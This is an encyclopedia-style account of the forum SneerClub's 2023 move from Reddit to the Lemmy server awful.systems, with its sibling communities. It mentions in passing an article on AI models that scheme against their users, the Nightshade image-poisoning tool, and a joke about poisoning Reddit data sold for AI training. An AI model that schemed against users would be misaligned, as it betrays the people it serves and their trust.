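# SneerClub's 2023 move from Reddit to awful.systems

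## SneerClub, Reddit's API dispute and the Lemmy software

SneerClub is an online forum that mocks the rationalists, the community that grew up around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and writes about the danger of artificial intelligence. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, became the community's other gathering place. The forum also mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and predictions that AI will destroy humanity. SneerClub began as the subreddit r/SneerClub, a volunteer-run forum on Reddit. In June 2023, during a dispute between Reddit and its users over the price of access to the site's data, members set up a new forum on awful.systems, a small independent server that runs the free forum software Lemmy.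 By April 2026, the awful.systems forum linked to an active "twin" on Reddit.

### What r/SneerClub was for

The forum takes its name from a comment by Yudkowsky, one of its targets. Yudkowsky wrote that the internet keeps producing "Sneer Clubs", groups of people who enjoy picking on designated targets and congratulating each other on the hits. The examples were RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that had turned against LessWrong, and a Harry Potter fan forum that disliked Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Yudkowsky guessed that such clubs attract people high in the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and called them bullies. r/SneerClub's moderators put the comment in the sidebar, the panel of text next to a subreddit's posts. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club*, a short entry on the forum, reprints it.

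That entry gives two founding dates, 2016 in the opening line and 2015 in a slogan linked to r/badphilosophy, a subreddit for mocking bad philosophy. r/badphilosophy was one of several "bad academics" subreddits, where people collect amateur mistakes in a particular field, and Yudkowsky and LessWrong often came up there. When a newcomer asked where r/SneerClub had come from, a member explained that this material didn't fit neatly into any one of those subreddits, so somebody made a single place for all of it. The member said this had happened "a couple years" earlier, which would date the exchange to about 2018. In a later thread, another member similarly said that r/badphilosophy had been getting too many posts about one group of people.

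Members agreed much less about r/SneerClub's purpose. The one who told the founding story thought it was for venting, and not only about politics. Another divided the members into idealists, who wanted a decent conversation about how rationalism might improve, and cynics, who came for the jokes, and happily identified as a cynic. A third thought the subreddit would be most useful if "refugees" from the rationalist world used it to work out what had gone wrong there. The newcomer had noticed a lot of Marxists. One of the Marxists agreed that they were overrepresented and attributed this to how they were received on rationalist sites, while another member found them verbose and beside the point. The closest anyone came to naming a shared principle was to say that members should not be Nazis.

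Several of these people had started out as admirers. A former psychology student had enjoyed LessWrong's material on cognitive biases, then came to see it as watered-down textbook psychology under new names. A graduate student from a working-class European background had learned of the ideas through a rationalist girlfriend and found the libertarian, Silicon Valley outlook alienating. One uneasy member made an argument fairly close to Yudkowsky's theory, that a forum for making fun of any group, however deserving, will attract people who are hostile by nature unless somebody moderates it strictly.

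Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist and regular target of SneerClub, made the fullest case against the forum in *Not the critic who counts*. He accused it of taking single sentences out of context to make nerds look like right-wing villains, even those who were on the left or gave heavily to malaria prevention. He compared this with RoastMe, a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves for strangers to insult. He argued that nobody is too attractive or too interesting to roast, so a successful roast reveals very little about its victim, and he thought the same was true of SneerClub's sneers. He also complained that even if Yudkowsky was talking nonsense about AI, SneerClub's members never addressed whether minds far smarter than ours are possible and, if not, what rules them out.

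The RoastMe comparison seems to me the kind of objection a mocking forum cannot fully answer.

The complaint that the forum never discussed anything of substance was too strong, at least for its later years. When a visitor to r/SneerClub made the same charge, a member who works in quantum information replied with links to threads on physics, literature, architecture and how to cook asparagus. Elsewhere in that discussion, members argued over whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could maximise, and whether anyone can quantify the risk of extinction. This was roughly the conversation Aaronson had looked for years earlier. Eli Schiff, commenting on Aaronson's post, objected that harsh criticism is central to the pursuit of knowledge, and that SneerClub at least had a sense of humour. Aaronson answered that sneering is almost by definition the useless kind of criticism, and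 that he had found almost nothing funny on SneerClub. Schiff had not found it very funny either, but replied that criticism need not be constructive, that mockery has its uses in satire, and that the post was itself a sort of sneer.

Aaronson stopped reading the forum in January 2019 and announced the decision in late February. In *De-sneering my life*, he described spending hours every week on the forum and lying awake wondering why two thousand Redditors hated him. He called its members angry and depressed, and said they had adopted bad faith as a principle. Some of them replied in the comments. Much of the argument concerned the "Culture War" thread, a huge running discussion of race, gender and immigration on the subreddit for Alexander's blog. One commenter said they had spent more than two years there arguing calmly against white nationalists, had lost to opponents who were more numerous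 and had more time, and now read SneerClub for catharsis. Another disliked the sneering but had wanted a forum where people would call a white nationalist a white nationalist. A third distinguished recent arrivals like these, who were harsh about Alexander without hating him, from the moderators and old guard, whom this commenter considered trolls.

These accounts come from volunteers on a blog hostile to SneerClub, not from a representative sample, but the "refugees" in SneerClub's own threads tell similar stories. Aaronson was unmoved. He joked that joining SneerClub to change Alexander's mind was like joining the Taliban to improve American policing, though he granted that SneerClub was sometimes right about politics. When one member said that SneerClub wrote about Aaronson only because he kept writing about it, Aaronson replied that its attacks had come first.

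SneerClub's sidebar on awful.systems uses a newer name for the forum's targets: "hurling ordure at the TREACLES, especially those closely related to LessWrong". TREACLES is an anagram of TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL* by DAIR, the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their argument that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence rests on values with roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Critics dispute whether seven such different movements belong together. SneerClub takes the grouping for granted in its pun, but its sidebar still emphasizes the forum's old target, people close to LessWrong.

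### The price of Reddit's data

An application programming interface (API) lets outside programs read from a site and post to it. Reddit had offered a free one since 2008. Developers used it to build phone apps that many people preferred to Reddit's own, and tools for volunteer moderators. Companies also used Reddit's data to train large language models. On 18 April 2023, ahead of a planned stock market listing, Reddit announced that it would start charging for API access. Fortune (2023) reported that the chief executive, Steve Huffman, saw no need to give the value of Reddit's conversations "to some of the largest companies in the world for free". Access would remain free for moderation tools and academic research.

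On 31 May Christian Selig, developer of the popular phone app Apollo, published the price Reddit had quoted him, which was $12,000 for 50 million requests. He estimated Apollo's bill at up to $20 million a year, which at that rate buys about 7 billion requests a month. On 8 June he announced that Apollo would close at the end of the month, and the developers of several other apps did the same. Reddit made an exception for non-commercial apps designed for accessibility, but a moderator of r/Blind complained that the company had not explained which apps would qualify.

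The blackout began on 12 June, and more than 7,000 subreddits went private or restricted new posts. The organisers had planned for it to last 48 hours, but many subreddits continued for longer. According to Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), the protesters were worried about moderation and about access for disabled users. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2023) carried on 17 June, Huffman called the change "a business decision that we're not negotiating on". Reddit also cited cost, saying that it could no longer subsidise businesses that used its data on a large scale, and a spokesman described the new prices as comparable to the company's own expenses.

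Reddit then warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their subreddits private. Some teams reopened. Others allowed only jokes, or labelled their forums as adult content to keep advertisements away, and Reddit removed some of the moderators responsible. The new prices took effect, and Apollo and several rivals shut down on 30 June. On 21 July Reddit took over r/malefashionadvice, whose community was being urged to move to the chat service Discord and the newsletter site Substack. It made an official account the moderator and advertised for new volunteers. Moderators could lead their members elsewhere, but Reddit kept control of the subreddit, including its address and years of posts.

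On 30 September 2026 Reddit announced further restrictions on outside access. It would stop supporting RSS, the format that lets people follow a site's new posts in a separate reader, on 13 November, and end public access to the API in March 2027. Under Reddit's timetable, quoted in Heer (2026), *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, unregistered apps would lose API access earlier, from 12 January 2027. Some summaries instead give November 2026 for the end of the API. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, reported that moderators could switch their alerts to a Discord app, while everyone else would get no replacement for RSS. More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move to Reddit's own developer platform, and the company was offering $1,000 to each eligible app that completed the move.

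Reddit blamed automated scraping for the end of RSS. Downes (2026), in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, called this "almost certainly not the real reason" and pointed to Huffman's remarks to investors that logged-in users see better-targeted advertisements and already bring in over 80% of revenue. But Huffman also mentioned scraping in those remarks. Reddit sells both advertising and data, so it had two motives for ending RSS, and nothing in the public record shows which mattered more.

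### How a post travels on Lemmy

Lemmy is free software for running a forum site. Anyone can install it, and no company controls all Lemmy sites the way Reddit controls its own. Each installation, called an "instance" or server, has its own administrators, accounts and rules. The forums on a server are called communities and are the equivalent of subreddits. Servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a public standard that the microblogging software Mastodon also uses. People call the whole network the fediverse.

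When a member of awful.systems posts in the SneerClub community there, the post can reach a reader on another server, say reader.example, only if somebody on that server has already subscribed to the community under its full address, sneerclub@awful.systems. When that person subscribes, their server sends a follow request to awful.systems, which accepts it and adds reader.example to the list of servers that receive the community's posts.

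When the member submits the post, the awful.systems server saves it in its own database and sends it to every server on its list of subscribing servers. The software at reader.example checks the message's digital signature and saves a second copy, which is what the reader sees. The reader's replies and votes go first to awful.systems, the community's home, and from there to all the other subscribing servers.

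Lemmy soon copies a post to many servers, so old posts from awful.systems remain readable elsewhere if the site goes offline. The copies are incomplete because a server generally starts copying a community's posts when one of its users first subscribes, and it misses most earlier ones. If a later correction or deletion doesn't reach a server, the old text stays up there.

The post's author can delete it, and the community's moderators or the administrators of awful.systems can remove it. In each case, awful.systems notifies the other servers, which normally hide their copies too. An administrator of reader.example can remove only that server's copy, so the post stays up everywhere else and its author may never learn of the removal. Similarly, administrators of awful.systems can ban a visiting account from their own communities, but only the account's home server can close it.

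The bluntest tool is defederation, in which an administrator blocks an entire server. If awful.systems blocked reader.example, the two would stop exchanging posts, comments and votes, and reader.example's copy of SneerClub would keep its old posts but receive no new ones. The block would also affect communities hosted on other servers. Users of reader.example could still comment there, but people reading the same thread through awful.systems would not see those comments.

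## How r/SneerClub closed, what moved and what returned to Reddit

r/SneerClub closed during the API dispute, but the exact date is unknown. It may or may not have been among the thousands of subreddits that, as Morris reported in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (2023), had gone dark by the morning of 12 June. The moderators may have made it private, which hides everything from outsiders, or restricted it, which stops new posts but leaves the old ones readable. Who announced the closure, and for what reasons, is also unclear. Nor is there a reliable figure for subscribers. Aaronson's two thousand hostile Redditors were a round number in a complaint, more than four years before the closure.

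The opening of the new forum is easier to date. Lemmy shows a community's age at the foot of its sidebar, and copies of SneerClub's pages on other servers preserve that line from different years. In about July 2025, the sidebar beside a comment by pja (2025), an awful.systems member, read "founded 2 years ago". The sidebar on SneerClub's front page still said the same in mid-April 2026. If Lemmy rounds ages down to whole years, the community was at least two years old in July 2025 and less than three in April 2026, so it was founded between about April and July 2023. June fits, but this range is too wide to show whether the new forum opened before, during or after the blackout. The awful.systems server could also be older than the SneerClub community on it.

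Given the timing, the API dispute is the obvious cause, and r/SneerClub's moderators had practical reasons to care about it. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, said in a statement carried by Fortune that many moderators depend on outside apps and data archives, and that API access helps them "more quickly respond to spam, bigotry, and harassment". r/SneerClub had some need for that help. One member recalled that rationalists had known about the subreddit for years and that their "brigading", or arriving in numbers from another forum to argue and vote, had been "pretty intense". This need may have influenced the decision to leave, but that is a guess.

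Some moderators of r/StarTrek and two related subreddits also started a Lemmy server, StarTrek.website, during the protest. A member of The Motte, a forum that had already left Reddit, noticed in its *Culture War Roundup for the week of June 5, 2023* (2023) that people were mostly looking at federated sites and ignoring smaller Reddit lookalikes such as Saidit and Hubski. The member wasn't sure why, but a plausible reason is that the owners of a lookalike could one day do what Reddit had just done.

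### What SneerClub could take with it

Reddit has no function for moving a subreddit to another site. SneerClub could copy over its old rules and reuse its name, since a Lemmy community can have any name not already in use on its server. Its moderators could resume their role if the new server's administrators gave them the powers. But members had to open new accounts and subscribe again, and the votes on their old posts stayed on Reddit, as did their karma, Reddit's running total for each account.

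Some people seem to have kept their usernames. A joke in an old r/SneerClub thread implies that dgerard was a regular there, and an account with that name posts often in the awful.systems forum. Lemmy cannot verify that an account belongs to the Reddit user of the same name, so members had to trust that it did or confirm it elsewhere.

The most important loss was probably the new readers who came across the subreddit by chance. The person who started that old thread had used Reddit for about ten years without seeing r/SneerClub, then found it by accident after searching for "effective altruism" to get advice on giving to charity. Another reader subscribed after Reddit unexpectedly recommended the subreddit. A third had joined the subreddit for Slate Star Codex, and Reddit then suggested r/SneerClub as well. This reader took the two for "competing philosophies" and looked forward to discussions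 that were at least halfway intelligent.

Lemmy has no network-wide equivalent of the way Reddit helps users find related communities. The first subscriber on each server must already have heard of SneerClub. In June 2023, a member of The Motte predicted that most of the big subreddits would stay on Reddit because hardly any other site made related communities so easy to find.

In about August 2024, more than a year after the move, SneerClub dropped a restriction on links that it had copied from Reddit. According to the announcement, the rule "was in place on the Reddit sneerclub", had confused people there too, and was "not how the platform works". Members could now link to anything worth sneering at "AT WILL WITH WILD ABANDON". The rule's wording and original purpose are unclear. Subreddits that mock other forums often restrict direct links so that nobody can accuse them of sending people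 over to vote and argue. r/SneerClub may have had the same worry, but awful.systems had no company above the moderators to receive such complaints.

### The archive of old threads

awful.systems also hosts copies of old Reddit threads under the heading "r/SneerClub archives". The thread that began with the search for effective altruism is a good example of how much they preserve. The opening question is there, and so are the answers, which range from a patient account of who the rationalists are to "we are jocks who beat up nerds". Replies sit under the comment they answer, so most of the conversation is easy to follow, and the links in the comments are intact.

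The republished comments are missing the commenters' names, dates and votes. When a visitor calls the subreddit a circlejerk, several long replies defend it, but a reader can't tell how many people wrote them or whether the rest of the forum agreed. Usernames survive only where someone typed them into a comment, as when a participant credited u/jaherafi with a clear explanation. A reader has to date the thread from clues, such as a link to British population projections based on 2020 figures. Leaving out the names gives some privacy to people who never agreed to have their comments republished, whether or not anyone intended that.

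The archive can also mislead readers. In the archived r/SneerClub thread about the forum's origins, Yudkowsky's comment on "Sneer Clubs" appears among the replies with nothing to identify it as his. A reader who hadn't seen it elsewhere would assume an unusually hostile visitor wrote it. Further up, someone gives thanks for "really valuable" links, but the comment containing them is missing, presumably because its author or a moderator deleted it.

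The archive still depends on Reddit in places. The member who works in quantum information listed favourite threads on physics and asparagus, and the archived copy of that list still links to Reddit. If r/SneerClub went private, those links stopped working for outsiders, whether or not the archive had its own copies of the threads.

The archived page on awful.systems also omits the subreddit's sticky post and sidebar, both of which came up in the conversation. One member told the newcomer to read the sticky post, a notice that moderators fix to the top of a subreddit. Others argued about the sidebar. One person wanted it to describe the forum plainly, and another replied that this would be no fun, since working out how the sidebar applied was a rite of passage.

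It is unclear how the copies were made. For years, an obvious source would have been Pushshift, a service that collected Reddit posts in bulk. Researchers used it for datasets, and moderators used it to look up deleted comments. A member of The Motte said it went down shortly before the blackout because it had kept comments that users had deleted, which violated Reddit's privacy terms. The same member said it would return only for moderators, who could search only their own subreddits. So copying a subreddit's history became harder at a time when many moderators had a reason to do it.

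### The return to Reddit

In mid-2024 a post on SneerClub's awful.systems page said that headlines about Google's AI Overview "pulling Reddit shitposts" had "inspired the return". It added that if Reddit was going to sell its data to Google, maybe people should "flood the zone with sludge". AI Overview, the machine-written answer that Google puts above its search results, had been repeating old Reddit jokes as facts, including advice to eat glue. Google was paying Reddit $60 million at the time under a data-sharing agreement. 404 Media noted that when the companies announced the deal, people had joked that Reddit's nonsense would end up poisoning Google's AI.

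The post doesn't name r/SneerClub, but that is most likely what it means, because sludge posted on awful.systems would not affect the data that Reddit sells. The remark could also describe one person's return to Reddit. The post is undated, but it was written after AI Overview's mistakes made headlines in late May 2024. It was also written before early August, because SneerClub's page in early October listed posts from newest to oldest and showed it below one that was two months old.

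The link to Reddit seems to have come later. The sidebar in SneerClub's copy on another server did not mention Reddit in early October 2024, but by about July 2025 it included the line "See our twin at Reddit". The subreddit had therefore reopened by the summer of 2025, or by about a year earlier if the post about "the return" meant r/SneerClub. The missing link in October is weak evidence that the subreddit was still closed, since the moderators may not have added it yet, or the change may not have reached the other server.

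The word "our" suggests that the people on awful.systems were on good terms with whoever ran the reopened subreddit. This was not guaranteed, since Reddit had taken r/malefashionadvice away from its moderators for keeping it private, as Al-Sibai reported in *E Tu, Reddit?*.

By early 2026 some members were reading both forums. In about January, dgerard reposted an item that was "originally on reddit sneerclub" because Reddit "didn't like" its links to the Substack newsletter of Curtis Yarvin, a political writer hostile to democracy. It is unclear whether a person or an automatic filter had rejected the links, but awful.systems, as an independent server, could carry them. In about February a member called lurker copied over another post from r/SneerClub so that readers on awful.systems "wouldn't miss out". In April a member called Soyweiser started a thread about a news story after noticing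 that neither forum had one. The two reposts show that r/SneerClub by then had discussions of its own and did more than direct readers to the new site.

### TheMotte and other forums that left

TheMotte, the forum whose members were discussing the API dispute in June 2023, had left Reddit the year before. It descends from Slate Star Codex through the Culture War thread that drove some of Alexander's readers to SneerClub. Reagle's *Community fission*, a set of teaching slides about subreddits that moved to their own sites, quotes the 2022 announcement by a user called ZorbaTHut. ZorbaTHut complained that Reddit had become "increasingly hostile" and had removed a comment about the meaning of different kinds of parentheses, presumably including the triple ones that antisemites put around Jewish names. ZorbaTHut argued that the forum had to leave Reddit to survive, and that on its own servers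 it would no longer be under the direct control of anyone "with less power than an actual government".

When the API dispute began, several members were pleased to be out of it. One reminded the others that the forum had left because of Reddit's "hostile rules and censorship regime". Another hoped the new prices would weaken moderators who had, in this member's view, made Reddit a left-wing echo chamber. A former moderator expected the opposite, comparing the idea to taking away the police's radios and cars in the hope of better policing. Someone else was disgusted that people would celebrate anything if it hurt the other political side.

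They also knew what leaving had required. In another thread that month on The Motte, one member pointed out that running a website is a lot of unpaid work. Another doubted it was much more work than moderating a subreddit, but thought a forum needed a few trusted people with strong technical skills and enough regulars willing to keep posting at a new address. SneerClub needed the same things, although Lemmy gave it ready-made software and let people with accounts on other servers join in.

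The two forums differed in how easily they could return to Reddit. TheMotte objected to Reddit's limits on what people could say, so returning would have meant accepting the rules that had driven it out. If SneerClub left over the price of API access, its members could object to Reddit's conduct and still post there without changing what they wrote.

Most of the forums in Reagle's slides are closer to TheMotte. The moderators of Female Dating Strategy, a dating-advice subreddit for women, complained of harassment and malicious reports, and moved partly because they expected Reddit to ban them eventually. Reddit banned r/GenderCritical, a feminist subreddit, and a month later its former moderators launched Ovarit as a replacement. Within weeks it had more than 1,600 users and nearly 15,000 comments. In April 2025 Ovarit announced that it was closing.

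Reagle also covers r/The_Donald, a subreddit for Donald Trump supporters that moved to its own site. Savvas Zannettou, one of the researchers who studied that move, found that users became more active afterwards, and also more toxic and more radical. Checking whether something similar happened to SneerClub, which already had a reputation for hostility, would require following the same people from one site to the other. The awful.systems archive is little help with that because it lacks usernames and dates.

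Subscriber numbers don't measure how many people stayed, either. The awful.systems community grew from 969 subscribers in October 2024 to 1,247 in April 2026, but some of them may never have used r/SneerClub, and the count includes anyone who stopped reading without unsubscribing.

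## The communities on awful.systems

SneerClub is one of at least five communities on awful.systems. By the autumn of 2024, TechTakes, which mocks the technology industry, seems to have had more subscribers than SneerClub. NotAwfulTech is for technology that members like, FreeAssembly is for their own projects in software and art, and MoreWrite is for their essays.

### SneerClub and TechTakes

SneerClub's sidebar allows posts about "AI-Industrial-Complex grift" only if they have enough to do with the rationalists' fears of AI doom, and it notes that "TechTakes may be more suitable". A post about a company exaggerating what its chatbot can do therefore belongs on TechTakes, unless it also concerns predictions that chatbots will end the world.

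In mid-April 2026 SneerClub's front page was mostly about rationalists' writings, events and organisations. One member had gone through tax returns and court filings to work out who owns Lighthaven, a Berkeley event venue that rationalists use. Another had found an essay Alexander published on April Fool's Day 2018, arguing that something very like God must exist. The essay assumes that two copies of a mind share a single stream of consciousness, which the member thought transhumanists needed in order to count uploading a mind to a computer as survival. The page's 25 posts went back about four months, a rate of roughly six a month.

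In September 2024, TechTakes used its sidebar to invite people to vent when a "big brain tech dude" had a clueless opinion on Hacker News, the discussion site of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It also welcomed "VC foolishness" (VCs are venture capitalists). That summer a member parodied a manifesto from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had sorted politicians into those who support "Little Tech", those who oppose it and those in between. In the parody, politicians who want hamburger get hamburger and those with questions see the shift supervisor.

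Other posts were closer to ordinary news. One shared a report that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to its authors' research for almost £8 million, and that authors complained they had no chance to opt out. Another recommended an interview with Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face about the energy costs of generative AI. A sociologist who studies technology culture and the far right introduced a new blog and said it would be nice to complain about neoreactionaries, who reject democracy, with people who already knew what they were.

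It is unclear whether TechTakes began as a subreddit. Its sidebar doesn't mention one. In September 2024, the sidebar listed the awful.systems community as one year old, which suggests that it started in 2023.

The two communities overlap in what they discuss, partly because some of SneerClub's targets work for AI companies. In early 2026, a SneerClub member shared an article and mentioned learning from it that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the effective altruist charity evaluator GiveWell, was now at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Members can also discuss the same event in both communities. Before Soyweiser started SneerClub's thread about a news story in April, another member had posted Hacker News users' reactions to it in TechTakes' weekly thread, the Stubsack.

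### The Stubsack

The Stubsack is for remarks too short or too lazy for their own posts. It began in early 2024, after somebody suggested it and the general response was "yeah sounds cool". The opening notice of the first thread included the line "Let's see if this goes anywhere" and the comment that had inspired the thread, a complaint that Twitter was producing many eccentric right-wing "culture critics" and that awful.systems had nowhere suitable to mock them.

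Members soon moved off that subject in the first thread. A member called self was designing hardware to run lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical language for describing computation, and complained that much of the research on it came from people hoping to build a "machine god". Another member wanted to build a processor that worked with fluids.

By about April 2024 David Gerard, a server moderator who posts as dgerard, was opening these threads with the instruction "Go forth and be mid!" The threads now welcomed material on the subject of any awful.systems community. By that summer they were called Stubsack, presumably a pun on Substack. In August 2026 the notice still included the complaint about culture critics, along with a line giving Gerard the "credit and/or blame".

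A copy of the *Stubsack* (2026) thread for the week ending 1 February shows 209 posts by 47 people, or between four and five per person on average. The software on the server hosting the copy counts every comment as a post, so the total consists of the opening notice and 208 replies. BlueMonday1984, who opened the thread, adapted the usual notice for the season by inviting people into "the snowy surf of the abyss".

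One of the longest discussions was about an essay by the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram on the P versus NP problem. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Wolfram had studied it by going through small Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and observing their behaviour. A member called lagrangeinterpolator, who studies this branch of computer science, compared the method to testing a conjecture about all whole numbers on the first thirty. The member added that this comparison was too kind, because some Turing machines never stop and no general procedure can identify them.

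The more basic objection was that P and NP are classes of problems, not of machines. A machine that solves equations has to work for any equations it receives, so studying it means studying its behaviour on infinitely many inputs. lagrangeinterpolator thought Wolfram's examples ignored input altogether. Another member called this a mistake that students make in their first course on the subject. lagrangeinterpolator admitted to not having read most of the essay closely, so the claim about its examples is weaker than the general argument.

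Elsewhere in the thread, mirrorwitch proposed that everyone who regularly uses a chatbot suffers from some degree of "AI psychosis". On this theory, the user is like a cult leader and the chatbot is an endlessly agreeable follower. mirrorwitch openly offered no argument for these claims, which would need a good deal of support, especially the claim that there are no exceptions. Other comments were a line or two long. gerikson linked to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans may only watch, and commented "what absolute bullshit". lurker was amused that the agents had started a lobster religion that was also a cryptocurrency scam.

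The number of comments varies from week to week. A copy of the *Stubsack* (2026) thread for the week ending 22 February shows 129 posts by 34 people. Both totals could be too low, since comments don't always reach other servers and the copy may have been made before the discussion finished.

Members also use the thread to report their own encounters with AI. In June 2026 one described a final exam for trainee electricians that their instructor had been "encouraged" to prepare with a chatbot. The chatbot had cut the exam from 100 questions to 36 and changed a 30-millimetre pipe in one question to a 30-inch pipe, five times the largest size in the reference tables. The member thought the worst effect was having to wonder, during a timed exam, whether each odd question was a mistake or really was difficult.

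The notice encourages people to turn their better remarks into full posts, and some do. In early 2026, lurker decided an item was too important to leave in the Stubsack and moved it to SneerClub. BlueMonday1984 has expanded several comments into essays for MoreWrite.

### Pivot to AI

Many of TechTakes' posts link to Pivot to AI, Gerard's site about failures and excesses in the AI industry. Gerard had spent years writing critically about cryptocurrency, often with the journalist Amy Castor. Castor and Gerard (2023) used the phrase "we're pivoting to AI" in the headline of *Crypto collapse?*, published on 3 June 2023, about a week before the Reddit blackout. Gerard announced Pivot to AI on his cryptocurrency blog, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, on 24 June 2024, with the pitch "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI."

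In *obligatory*, xanni (2025) recommended Pivot to AI to readers of the Linux news site LWN. Gerard replied that Pivot to AI was directly inspired by Web3 Is Going Great, Molly White's running list of cryptocurrency disasters. He said White had given the project her blessing in the hope that people would stop asking her to make an AI version.

Gerard publishes an article on the site and posts the link to TechTakes, where members discuss it. A copy of Gerard's posting history shows 15 such links, one a day from 4 to 18 September 2025. The articles covered invented references in a Canadian education report, a British government trial in which Microsoft's Copilot had not raised productivity, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors. Gerard alone was posting to TechTakes at several times the rate at which all members posted to SneerClub in early 2026.

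Over the same two weeks Gerard posted five items to SneerClub, apparently none of them from Pivot to AI. They included New Scientist's unfavourable review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the website of a parody institute called the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers. This mostly follows the division in SneerClub's sidebar. One exception is the article for 18 September, about OpenAI's work on AI models that scheme against their users, which rationalists have worried about for years. Gerard put it in TechTakes, perhaps because the story was about a company.

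Gerard was still posting the links in late November 2025. By April 2026 the podcast version of the site, also called *Pivot to AI*, had reached 333 episodes, and Gerard was promising "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday". TechTakes members sometimes help with the reporting. In a post from the summer of 2024, apparently about a Pivot to AI story, the poster thanked the member self and boasted that "we appear to be the first to write up the outrage coherently".

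### NotAwfulTech, FreeAssembly and MoreWrite

TechTakes' sidebar directs people with "actually-good tech" to NotAwfulTech. According to NotAwfulTech's own sidebar, the technology doesn't have to be non-awful, "or else we wouldn't have any posts". The community was active by the autumn of 2023. Early posts covered text adventures, tools for programmers, and the demoscene, whose members write elaborate audiovisual shows for old or limited computers. Most posts drew fewer than ten comments. The busiest by far was a 2023 thread for Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, which drew 121 comments.

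NotAwfulTech allows posts about AI. One member recommended Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters digital pictures so that AI models trained on them get worse. A project can also be criticised after receiving a favourable post. In 2023 a member was impressed by Ladybird, a web browser that volunteers were writing from scratch, but by September 2025 Gerard was criticising the project over its funding.

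*FreeAssembly* is for making things rather than discussing them. Its sidebar calls it a "non-toxic design, programming, and art collective" and "the awful.systems answer to Hacker News". According to the founding post, the community had been planned for a long time, and the backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, had shown how badly open-source programmers needed such a place. An engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024. A contributor had hidden it there after spending years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts bullied the maintainer to hand over more control. The founders hoped to host members' code eventually, but for the time being recommended Codeberg, a non-profit service, over Microsoft's GitHub.

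Members have brought some projects to FreeAssembly, including an operating system that would turn an old laptop into a typewriter, and a thread there collects requests for changes to Philthy, the server's modified version of Lemmy. But much of what people post is conversation. They have swapped stories about badly handled layoffs and happy memories of learning to program. One recalled working out the formula for the distance between two points at school, to make simulated animals chase simulated plants. In 2024 people started several threads about a dispute over how Nix was run. Nix is a system for installing and configuring software, and members had praised it on NotAwfulTech. One of them was excited that two breakaway projects, Aux and Lix, now let people use the technology without the original community.

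MoreWrite asks members to post their writing and say what kind of criticism they want. According to its sidebar, honest feedback needn't be nice, "but don't be an asshole". Some essays continue discussions from elsewhere on the server. After news about Taylor & Francis, which owns the academic publisher Routledge, blakestacey proposed a small press run "by scholars, for scholars; by humans, for humans". The press would start with six books and pay its authors.

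blakestacey (2025), a physicist, also wrote a long review of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*. Part of it concerns why amplitudes, the numbers from which quantum theory calculates probabilities, should be complex. Aaronson argues that if an operation can run for one second, it should also be able to run for half a second, and that real numbers don't always allow this. A mirror reflection, for example, has no halfway stage. blakestacey replies that a theory with real amplitudes could simply leave out such operations and keep those that develop continuously from doing nothing, as ordinary quantum theory does. The review has its share of sneers, but it is also the kind of detailed argument that Aaronson once said SneerClub never offered.

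### Sizes and founding dates

The counts below come from copies of the communities' pages, most of which call subscribers "readers".

| Community | Earlier count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| SneerClub | 969 (October 2024) | 1,247 (April 2026) |
| TechTakes | none | 1,131 (September 2024) |
| NotAwfulTech | 511 (November 2025) | 541 (about February 2026) |
| MoreWrite | none | 164 (January 2026) |
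| FreeAssembly | none | 124 (December 2025) |

These copies are on different servers, so their numbers may not be strictly comparable. One undated copy of NotAwfulTech's page lists only one reader, presumably because that server was counting only its own users. A difference in counting could also explain the small gap between TechTakes and SneerClub in autumn 2024. Adding up the column wouldn't give the number of people on awful.systems, since anyone who subscribes to all five communities is counted five times.

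The ages in the sidebars are also approximate. In December 2025, FreeAssembly's sidebar read "founded 2 years ago", though the community was at most 21 months old. Lemmy pages therefore don't always round ages down, so SneerClub may have opened somewhat later than July 2023.

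## Who runs awful.systems, how it is moderated and which servers it blocks

At the start of 2024 awful.systems had at least two administrators, David Gerard and a programmer who posts as self. Lemmy marks an administrator's comments with an A and a community moderator's with an M. In a New Year thread on the site, Gerard has an A and self has both letters. By about April 2024 Gerard was also moderating TechTakes. A moderator can remove posts and ban people in one community, such as SneerClub. An administrator can do this anywhere on the server, and also decides who gets an account, which other servers to block and what software to run.

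The role of blakestacey, the physicist who reviewed Aaronson's book, is less clear. Another server's copy of a TechTakes thread from about April 2024 marks Gerard with an M for moderator but doesn't mark blakestacey, who was therefore probably not a TechTakes moderator at the time. The copy doesn't mark self, an administrator, either, apparently because other servers don't display the A for awful.systems administrators. So blakestacey could have had another role then, or gained one since.

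The New Year thread begins with four paragraphs of mock corporate prose, apparently by Gerard, about a company called Awful Systems that has "refactored the theory of re-sizing Lemmy". In reply, self posted as the engineer who has to build it: "wait we promised what to the client?" Later in the thread, self summed up 2023 as "many shitheads banned" and "many more to go". The plans for 2024 included a long-postponed Lemmy upgrade and probably extra disks, and self expected the upgrade to cause more trouble.

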